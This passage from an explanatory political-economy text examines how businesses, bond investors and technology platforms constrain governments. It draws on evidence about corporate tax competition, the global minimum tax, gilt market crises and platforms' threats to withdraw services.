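In the other, respondents took the role of policymakers and learned the actual tax rate of a group of competing countries. When that rate was lower than the American one, the rate they chose for the United States fell by seven points. Reminding them that lower company taxes might mean higher taxes on individuals didn't weaken the effect.

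Because the experiments randomly assigned what people read, they can identify the effect of the information. They can't show that voters react this way during a real tax debate, where they hear from both sides. People also tend to give lower answers after reading a low number, which may explain part of the seven points. Still, the result suggests another way step 5 of the structural argument could work. A minister who isn't worried about companies leaving may expect voters to worry about it. Business could then also gain from publicity about this risk. Ashok and Gaikwad found that American politicians and media mentioned foreign competition much more often than fairness when discussing company taxes.

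### How much investment responds

Ruud de Mooij and Sjef Ederveen (2003) compared the results of 25 studies of foreign investment. In the median estimate, a tax rate one percentage point higher reduced foreign investment by 3.3 per cent. The statistics behind this seemingly strong response include purchases of existing companies and money that merely passes through a country on its way elsewhere, neither of which adds or removes a factory.

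To study how taxes affect investment in factories and machines, researchers compare firms that a tax change affected with similar firms that it didn't. Eric Zwick and James Mahon (2017) studied American laws that let companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner, which gives a bigger benefit to industries that buy long-lived machines. Investment in eligible equipment rose by about 10 per cent between 2001 and 2004 and by about 17 per cent between 2008 and 2010. Danny Yagan (2015) examined the large American cut in dividend tax in 2003. The cut applied to one legal type of company but not to another, and Yagan found no difference in how much the two invested afterwards.

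Both results are consistent with the formal models, in which a tax's effect on investment depends on its design, because a dividend tax falls mostly on profits from machines that companies already own. But the comparisons measure only the difference between the two groups, so they leave out any effect on both, such as when a tax cut makes the whole economy grow or frightens lenders by enlarging the deficit.

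### Moving profits without moving factories

A multinational can often avoid a country's tax without closing anything there, by moving its reported profit to another country. Economists call this *profit shifting*. Suppose a German drug company sells a patent to its Irish subsidiary, and its German factory then pays the subsidiary a royalty for every pill it makes. The company now reports less profit in Germany and more in Ireland, but the factory and its workers stay where they were.

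Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated the scale of profit shifting in *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023). They compared how much profit companies reported for every dollar they paid in wages. In most countries, foreign-owned firms reported somewhat less than local ones. In tax havens they reported far more, including about $8 for each dollar of wages in Ireland. The study treated this excess as profit shifted from other countries, and concluded that multinationals moved 36 per cent of their foreign profits, or more than $600 billion, to havens in 2015.

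The method can't trace any particular payment. It assumes that foreign firms in havens would otherwise be about as profitable as local ones, but some may really be more profitable. Critics also argue that American statistics count some multinational profits twice, which would make the estimate too high. The OECD also finds that profits in low-tax investment hubs are high relative to the number of employees and the physical assets there, but it calls this evidence suggestive.

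The difference between moving reported profits and moving factories matters for the structural argument. Lindblom's recoil works through lost jobs, and a government that loses only reported profits loses revenue but no jobs. It can also tighten its accounting rules with less fear of unemployment than if it raised the tax on factories. But officials who see the tax base shrink may not be able to tell whether profits or factories are leaving, and a company has no reason to correct them if they assume that jobs will go next.

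### American incentives for new plants

American states compete openly for plants and offices. Slattery and Zidar, in *Evaluating State and Local Business Tax Incentives*, report that the typical state's incentives in 2014 equalled nearly 40 per cent of its corporate tax revenue. The average deal with a single firm cost $178 million for 1,500 promised jobs, or roughly $119,000 each, and poorer places paid more per job.

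To estimate what these subsidy deals achieve, Slattery and Zidar compared each winning location with the runner-up, which suggests what would have happened in the winning location without the firm. Employment in the firm's own industry rose by about 1,500 jobs, as promised, but they found no strong evidence that the wider local economy grew. The comparison measures what a place gains by getting the firm, but it can't establish whether the subsidy brought the firm there, because the firm might have chosen the winner anyway.

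Timothy Bartik (2018) reviewed earlier studies of business incentives and concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2 and 25 per cent of the firms that receive them. If so, at least three in four of the firms that states pay would have made the same decision without the incentive. These firms have leverage over states only because officials can't tell which firms would go elsewhere.

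California has tried to find out which firms need tax credits. Companies applying for the California Competes Tax Credit state how much credit they want and how much they will spend on new employees and investment over five years. The state scores each application by dividing the credit requested by the promised spending, so a company that asks for $2 million and promises $40 million scores 0.05. Officials start with the lowest scores and advance applications to a closer review until the total requested reaches twice the budget.

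No company knows where the cutoff for qualifying will fall, because it depends on everyone else's application. Companies just below it should therefore resemble those just above it, and later differences between them are probably due to the programme. This method is called a *regression discontinuity design*. Hyman, Freedman and colleagues (2023) used it in *Firm Responses to State Hiring Subsidies* to compare large applicants, and found that those that qualified increased employment and payroll in California by close to 25 per cent within three years. Most of the growth came from companies already in the state, and there was no strong evidence that they achieved it by cutting jobs in other states.

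This study provides some of the best evidence that an incentive can work, but its findings apply to companies near the cutoff in an unusually careful programme. Officials favoured firms that seemed likely to respond, paid only when a firm met yearly targets, and could take the money back. The study also tracked the recipients' own jobs in other states, so it provides less evidence about jobs lost at their competitors.

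One rule of the programme gives exit threats an official role. An application goes forward regardless of its score if the company's chief executive or finance chief certifies that, without the credit, the project would go to another state or the company would cut or move jobs. A false statement can lead to rejection, so the state has to judge whether the statement is true, as Seattle had to with Amazon.

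### The global minimum tax

The standard model of tax competition predicts that owners of capital can't escape a tax that every country charges. In October 2021 more than 135 countries and territories agreed to something close to such a tax, a minimum of 15 per cent on multinationals with annual revenue above €750 million. *Anticipatory effects of corporate tax shaming* (2026) cites an estimate that firms of this size account for about 95 per cent of the profits that companies shift to tax havens.

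The agreement works even if some countries keep low rates. Suppose a multinational earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. Another 10 per cent is due, and three rules determine who collects it:

- The low-tax country can charge the difference itself, through a *domestic top-up tax*.
- If it doesn't, the country where the group has its headquarters can collect the money under the *income inclusion rule*.
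- If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the *undertaxed profits rule*.

If a low-tax country does not collect the extra tax, another country therefore usually will. The rules exempt from this tax an amount of profit based on the company's local staff and physical assets. If that amount is €20 million in the example, the extra tax falls from €10 million to €8 million. The minimum tax thus falls most heavily on profits that companies move on paper, and leaves governments more room to compete for factories.

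Thomas reported for Reuters in July 2026 that more than 60 countries and territories had introduced the rules. China, India and the United States have not. In June 2025 the other members of the G7 group of large rich economies agreed to exempt American multinationals from parts of the system. After the deal, Congress dropped a proposal for extra taxes on investors from countries whose taxes, including digital services taxes, it judged unfair. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026) describes the terms that the wider group of countries accepted in January 2026. Multinationals with an American parent can be exempted from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on the grounds that the United States already taxes their domestic and foreign profits sufficiently.

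The exemption took effect for financial years from 1 January 2026. It does not cover domestic top-up taxes, according to Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework reaches agreement on Pillar Two side by side package*, so Ireland can still charge an American company 15 per cent on its Irish profits. But if a haven has no top-up tax, other countries can no longer collect the difference from an American group. The OECD is to finish reviewing the arrangement by 2029, according to RegFollower. The exemption benefited American multinationals, but the United States government made the threat behind it. As in the American case against UBS, a state with a large market changed what other governments could do.

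The first results cover 2024, before the exemption. An OECD study, *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, compared multinationals just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it. The larger ones paid higher effective tax rates (tax as a share of profit). The OECD (2026) reports no statistically significant evidence that they reduced investment or employment. Thomas puts the extra revenue at €79 billion to €109 billion, or 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of corporate tax receipts worldwide.

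This result counts against the fear that a coordinated tax would make investment fall suddenly. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because a company can't cancel a half-built factory, and one year is too short to see where it builds the next one. A firm just above the threshold may also respond differently from Apple or Microsoft. And a statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out a small effect.

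Some former havens are collecting more money. Ireland took a record €10.8 billion in corporate tax in November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026), though strong technology earnings contributed. The finance minister expects the 15 per cent rate to bring in €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the long term. The politician in charge of Guernsey's treasury said that fewer than 10 per cent of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, asks whether the extra revenue shows that the system works or will pay for another round of competition through other incentives.

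There are already signs of that competition. *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) examined 223 tax systems and found that headline rates fell more slowly after the 2021 agreement, while low-tax jurisdictions turned to incentives that the new rules treat favourably. A refundable research credit, for example, generally counts as company income rather than a reduction in tax, so it lowers the effective rate much less than a tax exemption of the same value. This before-and-after comparison can't show that the agreement caused the slowdown, because the OECD's average rate had already fallen to 21.2 per cent in 2020 and governments had pandemic debts to pay. The change in the form of incentives is easier to attribute to the agreement, since the rules reward it directly.

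### Labour and environmental standards

Companies might also move to avoid strict labour or environmental laws. In *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?*, Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati (2013) tested whether countries compete by weakening labour standards, using data on 135 countries from 1985 to 2002. When other countries' standards fell, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the laws, and strongest where standards were already weak. A government that wants to reassure investors can send out fewer inspectors without defending a new law in parliament. But as with the studies of tax rates, a shared cause could also explain the pattern, because unions may have been losing influence in many countries for the same reasons.

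Trade can have the opposite effect. Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Aseem Prakash (2009) studied 90 developing countries and found that those exporting mainly to countries with strong labour laws tended to adopt stronger laws. The link with actual working practices was weaker. The two studies are compatible if governments improve their laws to satisfy foreign customers and relax enforcement to satisfy investors.

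Whether a company can avoid an environmental rule by moving depends largely on whether the rule applies to a product or to the way a factory makes it. David Vogel, a critic of Lindblom, called the spread of strict standards from large markets the "California effect". A carmaker has to meet California's emission limits to sell cars there, wherever it builds them, so it can't avoid the limits by moving its factory. Once it has designed a cleaner car, it may even want other states to adopt the same limits, because its competitors would then have to meet them too.

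Pollution limits give factory owners a reason to build elsewhere. Michael Greenstone (2002) studied the American Clean Air Act, which imposed stricter rules on polluting plants in counties that failed to meet national air standards. Over the first 15 years, those counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to counties that met the standards. Some of the jobs probably moved to counties that met the standards, and the comparison counts those jobs twice, so it overstates the national loss. Officials in the counties with stricter rules still faced the loss of jobs that moved elsewhere.

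States have not steadily weakened their rules to compete with one another. David Konisky (2007) found that American states adjusted their enforcement of federal pollution laws to that of the states they competed with, becoming stricter as well as laxer. Federal law also set a minimum, which the cities of Indiana did not have in 1949. Environmental taxes show no sustained fall either. Many governments cut fuel taxes in 2022 and 2023, when energy prices soared, but voters' heating and petrol bills are enough to explain those cuts, and high-income countries have on balance raised environmental taxes since 2024.

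## Evidence from bond markets and credit ratings

A company may need years to build a factory in another country, so a tax's effect on investment is slow to appear in the data. Investors can sell government bonds within seconds, and bond prices change almost at once. Researchers can therefore date the reaction to a policy, sometimes to the hour, and compare it with what ministers did next. But bond prices also respond to oil prices, wars and foreign interest rates, so researchers can easily mistake a reaction to one of these for a reaction to the policy.

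### How a bond sale sets the cost of borrowing

A government bond is a promise to pay fixed sums on fixed dates. Suppose a bond promises £105 in a year. An investor who pays £100 for it earns a return, or *bond yield*, of 5 per cent. If other investors sell and the price falls to £99.06, the next buyer earns 6 per cent. The government loses nothing when investors trade old bonds, but nobody will buy a new bond at 5 per cent while a similar old one yields 6.

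Britain's Debt Management Office sold £4.5 billion of bonds maturing in 2032 on 27 October 2026, the day before the Budget. According to *Government issues debt at post-crisis high on eve of Budget* (Lyon, 2026), the 5.04 per cent yield was the highest on five-year British government bonds (gilts) since 2008. Investors still bid for 3.5 times the amount on offer, so creditors had made borrowing more expensive without refusing to lend.

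A rise in bond yields increases a government's interest bill gradually, as it refinances old debt. A government with debt equal to 100 per cent of GDP might refinance a tenth of it each year. If yields rise by one percentage point and stay there, its annual interest bill is higher by 0.1 per cent of GDP in the first year and by 1 per cent of GDP in the tenth, when it has refinanced all the debt. For an economy of £3 trillion, roughly the size of Britain's, that is £3 billion in the first year and £30 billion in the tenth. The higher rate on any new borrowing would add to these amounts.

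Ministers may feel the pressure much sooner, because they plan several years ahead. A British government rule limits borrowing for day-to-day spending, and the official forecaster expects the government to meet it in 2029–30 with £14.5 billion to spare. EconoTimes' *UK Gilt Yields Fall More Than Peers After Budget, Deutsche Bank Says* (2026) puts planned gilt sales for 2026–27 at £250.6 billion. If yields on those sales were one percentage point higher, the government would pay about £2.5 billion more in interest each year. If sales continued at that pace, the added annual cost would reach around £10 billion by 2029–30, or two-thirds of the margin. A chancellor who expects yields to stay high therefore has less to spend in this year's Budget, although most of the extra interest is not yet due.

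*The bond market's guide to appeasing the bond market* (Lyon, 2026) reports that Britain already spends more than £110 billion a year on debt interest. That is more than it spends on education.

### What bond investors look at

For *Global Capital and National Governments*, the political scientist Mosley interviewed and surveyed investment fund managers, mainly in 1997 and 1998, to learn which policies bond investors care about. When assessing rich countries, the managers watched a few broad indicators, above all inflation and the government's deficit relative to GDP. They took little interest in how a government divided its spending, for example between pensions and schools. One interviewee said that such policies greatly affect people living in a country but hardly affect markets.

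Interviews alone would be weak evidence, since managers may describe their methods as more orderly than they are. Mosley also analysed what determines interest rates across rich democracies, and reported in *Room to Move* that the pressure on their governments is "strong but narrowly defined". She concludes that global finance does not drive governments into a race to the bottom, especially in developed nations.

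Her explanation is that gathering information takes time. A manager who trusts a rich country to repay mainly fears inflation and a falling currency, and can judge both from a few overall figures. In a poorer country, default is a real possibility, so the manager also looks at labour laws, the composition of spending and who might win the next election. E-International Relations' *Class Matters* cites Mosley for the related point that limited access to foreign loans makes developing countries more vulnerable. *The Political Economy of Emerging Market Sovereign Bonds*, which draws on more than 41 interviews and on fieldwork among bond traders in Hong Kong, finds that conditions outside a poor country also affect how much it can borrow.

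Bond investors can severely constrain a government even when their demands are narrow. Mosley's investors would accept a large welfare state if the government raised enough tax to pay for it. But if the government expects higher taxes to drive companies abroad, it can neither tax nor borrow enough to fund the spending it wants. The result can be welfare cuts that neither group asked for, since the creditors care only about the deficit and the companies only about their tax bill.

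In Latin America, the pressure also changes over time. Campello (2016), in *The Politics of Market Discipline in Latin America*, attributes this to booms and crises that governments do not control. When commodity prices are low, exporters earn fewer dollars and tax revenue falls, so governments have to seek money abroad to pay their foreign debts. When dollars are plentiful, governments can ignore foreign investors more easily. Campello finds that left-wing presidents are most likely to carry out a left-wing programme when the currency is not under pressure.

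While Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva led the polls before Brazil's 2002 election, the yield on Brazil's dollar bonds rose to more than 20 percentage points above that on American ones. Lula promised to respect contracts and keep a budget surplus before interest, and after winning he raised the target for that surplus. In Argentina, the Justicialist party carried out one of the region's most extensive free-market programmes in the 1990s, when the country badly needed foreign money, and turned left in the 2000s as export prices rose. However, Argentina had also defaulted in 2001, so its standing with lenders was already poor by then.

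### Credit ratings and forced sales

Many investors rely on credit ratings, which are opinions about how likely a borrower is to repay. Three companies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, dominate the business. S&P's scale runs from AAA down to D, for default, and grades of BBB− and above count as *investment grade*. Its analysts score a state's institutions, economy, foreign balances, public finances and monetary policy from 1 (strongest) to 6. A published grid turns the scores into a provisional rating, and a committee votes on the final one. The score for institutions depends partly on a judgement of how reliably a government makes and keeps its policies, so opinions about politics can affect it.

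In *Arbiters or Meddlers?*, Barta and Johnston examined more than 600 S&P reports on European countries from 1999 to 2012. S&P gave lower ratings under left-wing governments and after decisions to maintain welfare commitments or the size of the public sector, even when Barta and Johnston allowed for differences in public finances and the economy. Its analysts were also more likely to question a government's promises and forecasts when the left was in power.

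This is good evidence of a pattern, but not necessarily of prejudice, because ratings are forecasts and an analyst may expect a left-wing government to spend more in future than today's figures show. *Rating Politics*, a later book by Barta and Johnston, describes a less direct process, in which agencies constrain policy without judging governments by their politics or policies as such. Either way, the findings qualify Mosley's, because a fund manager who checks only inflation, the deficit and the credit rating is relying on an agency that has looked at many other things, including welfare.

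Ratings can also compel investors to sell. A fund may promise its clients to hold only investment-grade bonds, or to track an index that excludes anything lower. If an agency downgrades a country below investment grade, the fund's manager has to sell even if she thinks the bonds are a bargain. In March 2020 Moody's became the last of the three main agencies to withdraw South Africa's investment grade. At the end of April the country's bonds dropped out of the FTSE World Government Bond Index, and funds that tracked the index had to sell them. The effect on South Africa is hard to measure, because the pandemic was driving money out of many poorer countries in the same weeks, and investors who foresaw the downgrade had sold earlier.

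Downgrades force few bond sales when a country's rating stays far above the investment-grade cutoff. The United States lost its last top rating in May 2025 and went on borrowing without difficulty. Poorer countries are more exposed to forced sales because more of them are rated close to the cutoff.

### Britain in September 2022

On 23 September 2022, Liz Truss's government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. It planned to abolish the top rate of income tax and cancel a rise in corporation tax from 19 to 25 per cent. The 30-year gilt yield rose from about 3.8 per cent the day before the announcement to more than 5 per cent early on 28 September. Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described the sequence of events in a letter to Parliament.

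| Date | Event | Change in long-term yields, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Bank of England announces its interest rate decision | Up about 0.2 |
| 23 September | Government announces tax cuts | Up 0.3 |
| 26 September | Pension fund managers warn the Bank of forced sales | 30-year yield up about 0.5 |
| 27 September | Brief recovery, then heavier selling | 30-year yield down 0.2, then up 0.67 by evening |
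| 28 September | Bank starts buying long-term gilts | 30-year yield down by more than 1 |

The forced sales came from *liability-driven investment* (LDI) funds. Pension schemes use these funds to hold gilts whose value moves with that of the pensions they owe, and the funds often borrow to buy more gilts than the schemes could afford outright. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) gives an example. A scheme with £100 puts £30 into an LDI fund, which borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts. If gilt prices fall by 20 per cent, the gilts are worth only the £120 the fund owes, and the scheme's £30 is lost. The scheme still has £70 elsewhere, but its trustees may need days to approve a transfer. The fund's lenders want more security at once, so the fund sells gilts, and the price falls further.

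To separate these sales from investors' reaction to the tax cuts, Pinter and colleagues compared gilts of similar maturity. The tax cuts should have affected them about equally, but LDI funds held much more of some than of others. At the worst point, forced selling lowered the price of the heavily held gilts by about 7 per cent relative to the rest. *Fire sales of safe assets* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024), a working paper the Bank published, put the discount at around 10 per cent. In both versions, the selling accounts for roughly half of the fall in prices. The estimate may be too low, because sales of some gilts probably pulled down the others too, and prices might have fallen further if the Bank had not stepped in.

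About half of the market reaction that looked like investors' judgement of Truss's policies therefore came from pension funds, which sold because of how they had arranged their borrowing, not because they disliked tax cuts. Cunliffe pointed out that a pension scheme could be better off overall after yields rose, because the value of the pensions it owed fell by more than the value of its assets. The announcement still set off the selling, so a crisis of that size required both the government's policy and the funds' debts.

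The government restored the top rate of income tax on 3 October. On 14 October, the day the Bank had set for ending its bond purchases, Truss dismissed the chancellor and reinstated the rise in corporation tax. A new chancellor cancelled most of the remaining cuts on 17 October, and Truss resigned three days later. Few cases of capital flight link a market reaction to a change of policy so closely. But Conservative MPs had also been objecting to the top-rate cut, and the party's poll ratings had collapsed, partly because lenders were withdrawing mortgages. The rise in bond yields probably determined the speed of the retreat, but it is less certain that the whole programme would have survived without it.

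### The American tariff pause of April 2025

On 2 April 2025, President Donald Trump announced tariffs of at least 10 per cent on most imports, with much higher rates for many countries. The yield on 10-year American government bonds fell from 4.20 to 4.01 per cent on 4 April, as investors moved money out of shares. It then rose to 4.26 per cent on 8 April and touched about 4.5 per cent overnight. On 9 April, hours after the higher rates took effect, Trump suspended most of them for 90 days. He told reporters that he had been watching the bond market and that people were getting "a little queasy".

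That remark is unusually direct evidence of what an official was thinking. But American share prices had also fallen by about 12 per cent in four trading days, and company heads and Republican senators were warning of a recession. Trump gave up only part of the policy, since he kept the general 10 per cent tariff and raised the rate on China to 125 per cent the same day.

The pause did not bring yields down, and they reached 4.48 per cent on 11 April. A rise of a quarter of a point adds little to a year's interest bill, so the cost of borrowing was probably not the main worry. Treasury prices usually rise when shares fall, so when both fell together it suggested that something might be going wrong in the Treasury market itself. Some hedge funds had borrowed heavily to trade Treasuries and were selling to repay their lenders, much as British pension funds had done.

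### Britain, France and Japan in 2026

In September 2025 Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, said that Britain had to "get beyond this thing of being in hock to the bond market" (Ma 2026, *The U.K. is getting a new prime minister*). By May 2026, as a contender for prime minister, he was telling ITV News that he supported the government's limits on borrowing (Islam, *Burnham seeks to calm markets by committing to fiscal rules*). He seems to have changed his position because he anticipated how bond investors would react, although he also had to reassure voters and Labour MPs who remembered the 2022 bond market crisis.

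Burnham took office as UK prime minister on 20 July and promised to use "any flexibility" within the rules. The 10-year gilt yield rose by 0.08 percentage points that day, to just above 5 per cent (GlobalCapital, *Which Healey did the Gilt market just get?*). Bond prices and the pound recovered slightly after Burnham named John Healey as chancellor (Kiderlin, Bahceli and John, *British gilt yields rise, sterling dips as Burnham becomes UK prime minister*). Investors had been more worried about Ed Miliband, a former energy minister who had favoured borrowing for green investment (Euronext, *New UK finance minister calms market*).

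Yields then rose anyway during a worldwide fall in bond prices, with the 10-year yield reaching an 18-year high of about 5.27 per cent on 2 September, according to Business Quarter's *Gilt surge tightens UK fiscal headroom* (2026). Days later the government sold 30-year gilts at a yield of 5.8168 per cent, the highest at any gilt sale since comparable records began in 1998.

Healey's Budget of 28 October put off the big decisions on defence and welfare, and paid for help with living costs by taxing banks, savers and landlords. *Healey avoids bond market backlash with 'placeholder Budget'* (Norman, 2026) reports that the 10-year yield fell by 0.02 points that day and the 30-year yield by 0.06. This fits Mosley's account well, because total borrowing did not surprise investors and they did not react badly to the choice of taxes. In *What Bond Markets Want From Andy Burnham*, published by the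 bond investor PIMCO, Beck-Friis (2026) had likewise asked for a smaller deficit over the next two years. It is harder to know what Healey would have done if yields had been lower, because fear of investors or disagreement within the government could have delayed the defence decision.

Much of the movement in gilt yields is unrelated to what British ministers do. Ma cites an IMF estimate that global factors accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation between 2020 and 2026. The economist Simon Wren-Lewis, in Mainly Macro's *Why governments should not be in hock to the bond market* (2026), notes that newspapers wrote about a "Burnham premium" when yields rose early in the by-election campaign that returned Burnham to Parliament. They published no such headlines when yields later fell, even though Burnham's chances of winning had improved.

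Global factors explain less about why the British government pays more to borrow than any other in the G7. The IMF's *Why Have UK Gilt Yields Moved Ahead of G7 Peers?* suggests that changes in who owns gilts and a growing role for domestic factors may have contributed, and finds signs that the market has been more fragile since September 2022. Burnham's government may therefore be paying higher interest because of a mistake the Conservatives made in that month's mini-budget.

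Lyon reports that France's 10-year bond yield rose by 1.73 percentage points between the start of the Iran war and late October 2026, while the American yield rose by just over one point. Energy prices and inflation probably explain the rise common to both countries, but the larger French increase may also reflect doubts about France. French governments have not always done what their creditors wanted. In autumn 2025, the government suspended an increase in the pension age to survive votes of no confidence, in the same weeks that Fitch and S&P lowered France's credit rating.

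In Japan, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called an election in January 2026 and proposed suspending the sales tax on food for two years. On 20 January the yield on 40-year bonds passed 4 per cent for the first time. Her conservative party won by a landslide in February, so the sharp rise in yields did not turn voters against it.

### Central banks as a shield

A central bank can create money and buy its government's bonds, which raises their price and lowers their yield. In July 2012 the yield on Spain's 10-year bonds went above 7.5 per cent because investors feared that Spain would default or leave the euro. On 26 July Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the currency. IFR, a financial news service, noted in 2022 that many people credit the remark with ending the euro debt crisis. In September 2012 the ECB announced that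 it could buy unlimited amounts of a country's shorter-term bonds. Spanish yields fell, and the ECB never had to buy any bonds under the scheme.

Britain entered 2012 with a larger debt than Spain relative to its economy, yet its 10-year yield that July was only about 1.5 per cent. Britain borrowed in a currency its own central bank issued, whereas Spain could not create euros. Wren-Lewis argues that markets cannot force a country like Britain to default. If investors panic for no good reason, the central bank will step in, and if they expect inflation, the government should worry about the inflation whether or not bond yields rise. He adds that higher yields affect only new borrowing, as in the example where a tenth of the debt is refinanced each year. A government like Britain's also has no fixed exchange rate to defend, unlike Mitterrand's in 1981.

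Japan went furthest in controlling its bond yields. From 2016 to 2024 its central bank held the 10-year yield near a target, initially around zero, by buying as many government bonds as it needed to. It came to own about half of them. Public debt was more than twice the country's GDP, but investors who thought that reckless could do little to raise the government's borrowing costs, though many sold the yen.

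Central banks find it much easier to hold bond yields down when inflation is low. Japan relaxed its cap on yields as prices began to rise, and in November 2026 the Bank of England raised its interest rate to 4 per cent because energy was expensive. Buying gilts to help the Treasury at such a time would add to the inflation that a central bank is trying to reduce.

The other limit is that the central bank decides when to help. The ECB's scheme was open only to governments that accepted conditions on their budgets. In 2022 Cunliffe insisted that the Bank's purchases were not meant to cap yields, and the Bank stopped them on the announced date although Truss's government was still in trouble. Its promise to buy gilts had mattered more than the purchases, which came to only £3.7 billion in the first six operations. A government with this protection depends less on investors but more on unelected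 officials, as Wilson found with Lord Cromer.

### The power of creditors

The recoil Lindblom described puts pressure on ministers through cancelled projects and lost jobs. Creditors can raise the government's borrowing costs directly, even while companies are expanding. This is also structural power, but creditors hold it, and their interests may differ from those of companies.

The interests of bond investors and companies clearly diverged in 2022. Truss wanted to keep corporation tax at 19 per cent, and the reaction of gilt investors helped to restore the rise to 25 per cent. In 2026 Healey taxed banks, and gilt yields fell. Creditors do not object only to socialism, since they also reacted against the right-wing governments of Truss, Trump and Takaichi. Unfunded tax cuts worry them just as unfunded spending does. This does not contradict Barta and Johnston, who studied how one agency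 judged governments with similar finances. A right-wing government can borrow too much and still receive a higher rating than a left-wing government with similar finances.

Creditors do not all want the same thing. The economist Daniela Gabor argues in The Guardian that bond investors welcome austerity because a slump leads people to expect lower interest rates, which raises bond prices. Her argument applies to investors who already own many bonds, but pension schemes that still have to buy them gain from high yields, as some British schemes did in 2022.

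A strategist quoted by Ma says foreigners own as much as 30 per cent of British government debt. Business Quarter's *UK gilt sale locks in record yield* (2026) reports that domestic investors, including pension schemes and insurers, supplied 71 per cent of the demand at September's record sale. Many workers are therefore creditors of the state through their pensions, but they seldom choose which bonds to buy or sell. A factory worker may vote for a government that promises to borrow more, while the manager of the worker's pension fund sells gilts when it does.

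## Technology companies' threats to leave a country

Since 2016 technology companies have threatened to withdraw services over laws on drivers, news, app stores, AI and encryption. They carried out some of these threats, so researchers can compare what the companies said with what they did. Millions of voters notice within minutes if a search engine or messaging app stops working, whereas most never notice when a fund sells government bonds. The company can also post its reasons where the service used to appear.

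### Withdrawing a service instead of an investment

When a carmaker cancels a plant, workers lose jobs and the government may later suffer for the weaker economy. Withdrawing an app eliminates few jobs, but users immediately lose something they rely on. They may blame the company, or they may blame the government for the law, in which case the company gains voters as allies.

A firm that cancels an investment keeps its money and can spend it elsewhere, but a platform that leaves a country loses its users there. Suppose a platform makes A$300 million a year in profit on A$1 billion of advertising sales in Australia. A levy of 2.5 per cent on those sales would cost it A$25 million, a twelfth of what it would lose by leaving. A threat to leave over such a levy is therefore hard to believe, unless the company fears that many other countries will copy the law. The threat is easier to believe when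 compliance would damage the service everywhere, as weakening a messaging app's encryption might.

A technology company can also reverse a withdrawal within hours, so it can withdraw briefly as a bargaining tactic. This would be impractical for a company with a half-built factory.

### Platform power

In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2020) call this influence *platform power*. A company has it if very large numbers of people have come to depend on its platform for goods, services or information. Politicians then avoid rules that might disrupt the service. Like Lindblom's recoil, this is largely automatic, but politicians fear angry users rather than a loss of investment.

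Culpepper and Thelen contrast platforms such as Amazon, which customers both depend on and love, with two older kinds of company. Americans depended on U.S. Steel but did not love it, while people love Lego but do not depend on it. People also depend on their electricity supplier, but they generally want the state to control its prices, so this dependence gives politicians a reason to regulate.

Platform power lasts only as long as users think of themselves mainly as consumers. It weakens when an issue sets users against the company, as in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from the big platforms. The European Parliament was working on a little-known privacy law at the time, and the outcry helped strengthen that law. Platform power also weakens when people think as citizens. In the United States, Uber presented itself as the consumer's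 champion against local taxi monopolies and added a button to its app that let users protest to city hall. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions focused the dispute on drivers who evaded the taxes that pay for the welfare state. One union's comic videos about "Poul Uberman" drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Uber left Denmark in 2017.

The users must also be able to vote in the place that regulates the company. Uber's passengers mostly live in the city that regulates it, but Airbnb's guests live elsewhere, and Culpepper and Thelen suggest this is why mayors have restricted Airbnb more. They expect courts and independent regulators to resist platforms better than legislatures do. In India, Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free but limited internet service and urged people to write to the telecoms regulator in support. The regulator complained that the company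 was turning a consultation into an opinion poll, and ruled against it in 2016.

Culpepper and Thelen acknowledge that these examples illustrate the theory but do not test it. The reasoning could be circular, because a researcher can explain any company's victory afterwards by saying that people were thinking as consumers, and any defeat by saying that they were thinking as citizens. A proper test would measure how people saw the issue before anyone knew the result.

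### What companies threatened and what they did

| Place and law | Threat | What the company did | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, 2016: fingerprint checks for drivers | Uber and Lyft would stop operating | Both left in May 2016 and returned in May 2017 | City kept the rule; Texas overrode it in 2017 |
| Australia, 2021: payment for news | Google would withdraw its search engine; Facebook would block news | Google stayed and signed deals; Facebook blocked news for about a week | Amended the law and passed it; added a levy in 2026 |
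| Georgia (US), 2021: app store payments | Apple might drop local investment projects | Never had to act | Legislature let the bill die |
| Canada, 2023: payment for news | Google and Meta would remove news | Meta blocked news; Google stayed and agreed to pay | Kept the law; fixed Google's payment |
| European Union, 2023: AI Act | OpenAI might stop operating | Took back the threat within days and stayed | Passed the law in 2024 |
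| Britain, 2025: order for access to encrypted data | Apple would withdraw services rather than weaken security | Withdrew one encryption feature | Dropped its demand for Americans' data, according to US officials |
| European Union, 2025: Digital Markets Act | Apple might stop selling some products | Delayed several features and kept selling | European Commission refused to repeal the law |
| Canada, 2026: Bill C-22 on police access to data | Signal would leave; Meta might withdraw encrypted services | Awaiting the final law | Senate passed the bill in December with modest amendments |

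Georgia is the only case in the table where the bill simply died, and Apple's threat there was about investment. The bill would have stopped app stores from forcing developers to use the stores' payment systems. Politico reported that Apple's lobbyists told legislators the company might pull out of a $25 million centre for historically Black colleges and a possible carmaking venture with Kia. But Apple and Google also lobbied hard against similar bills in other states, and those failed too, so the threat may not have been decisive. In 2025 a federal judge ordered Apple to let American apps direct customers to other ways of paying, which fits Culpepper and Thelen's expectation about courts.

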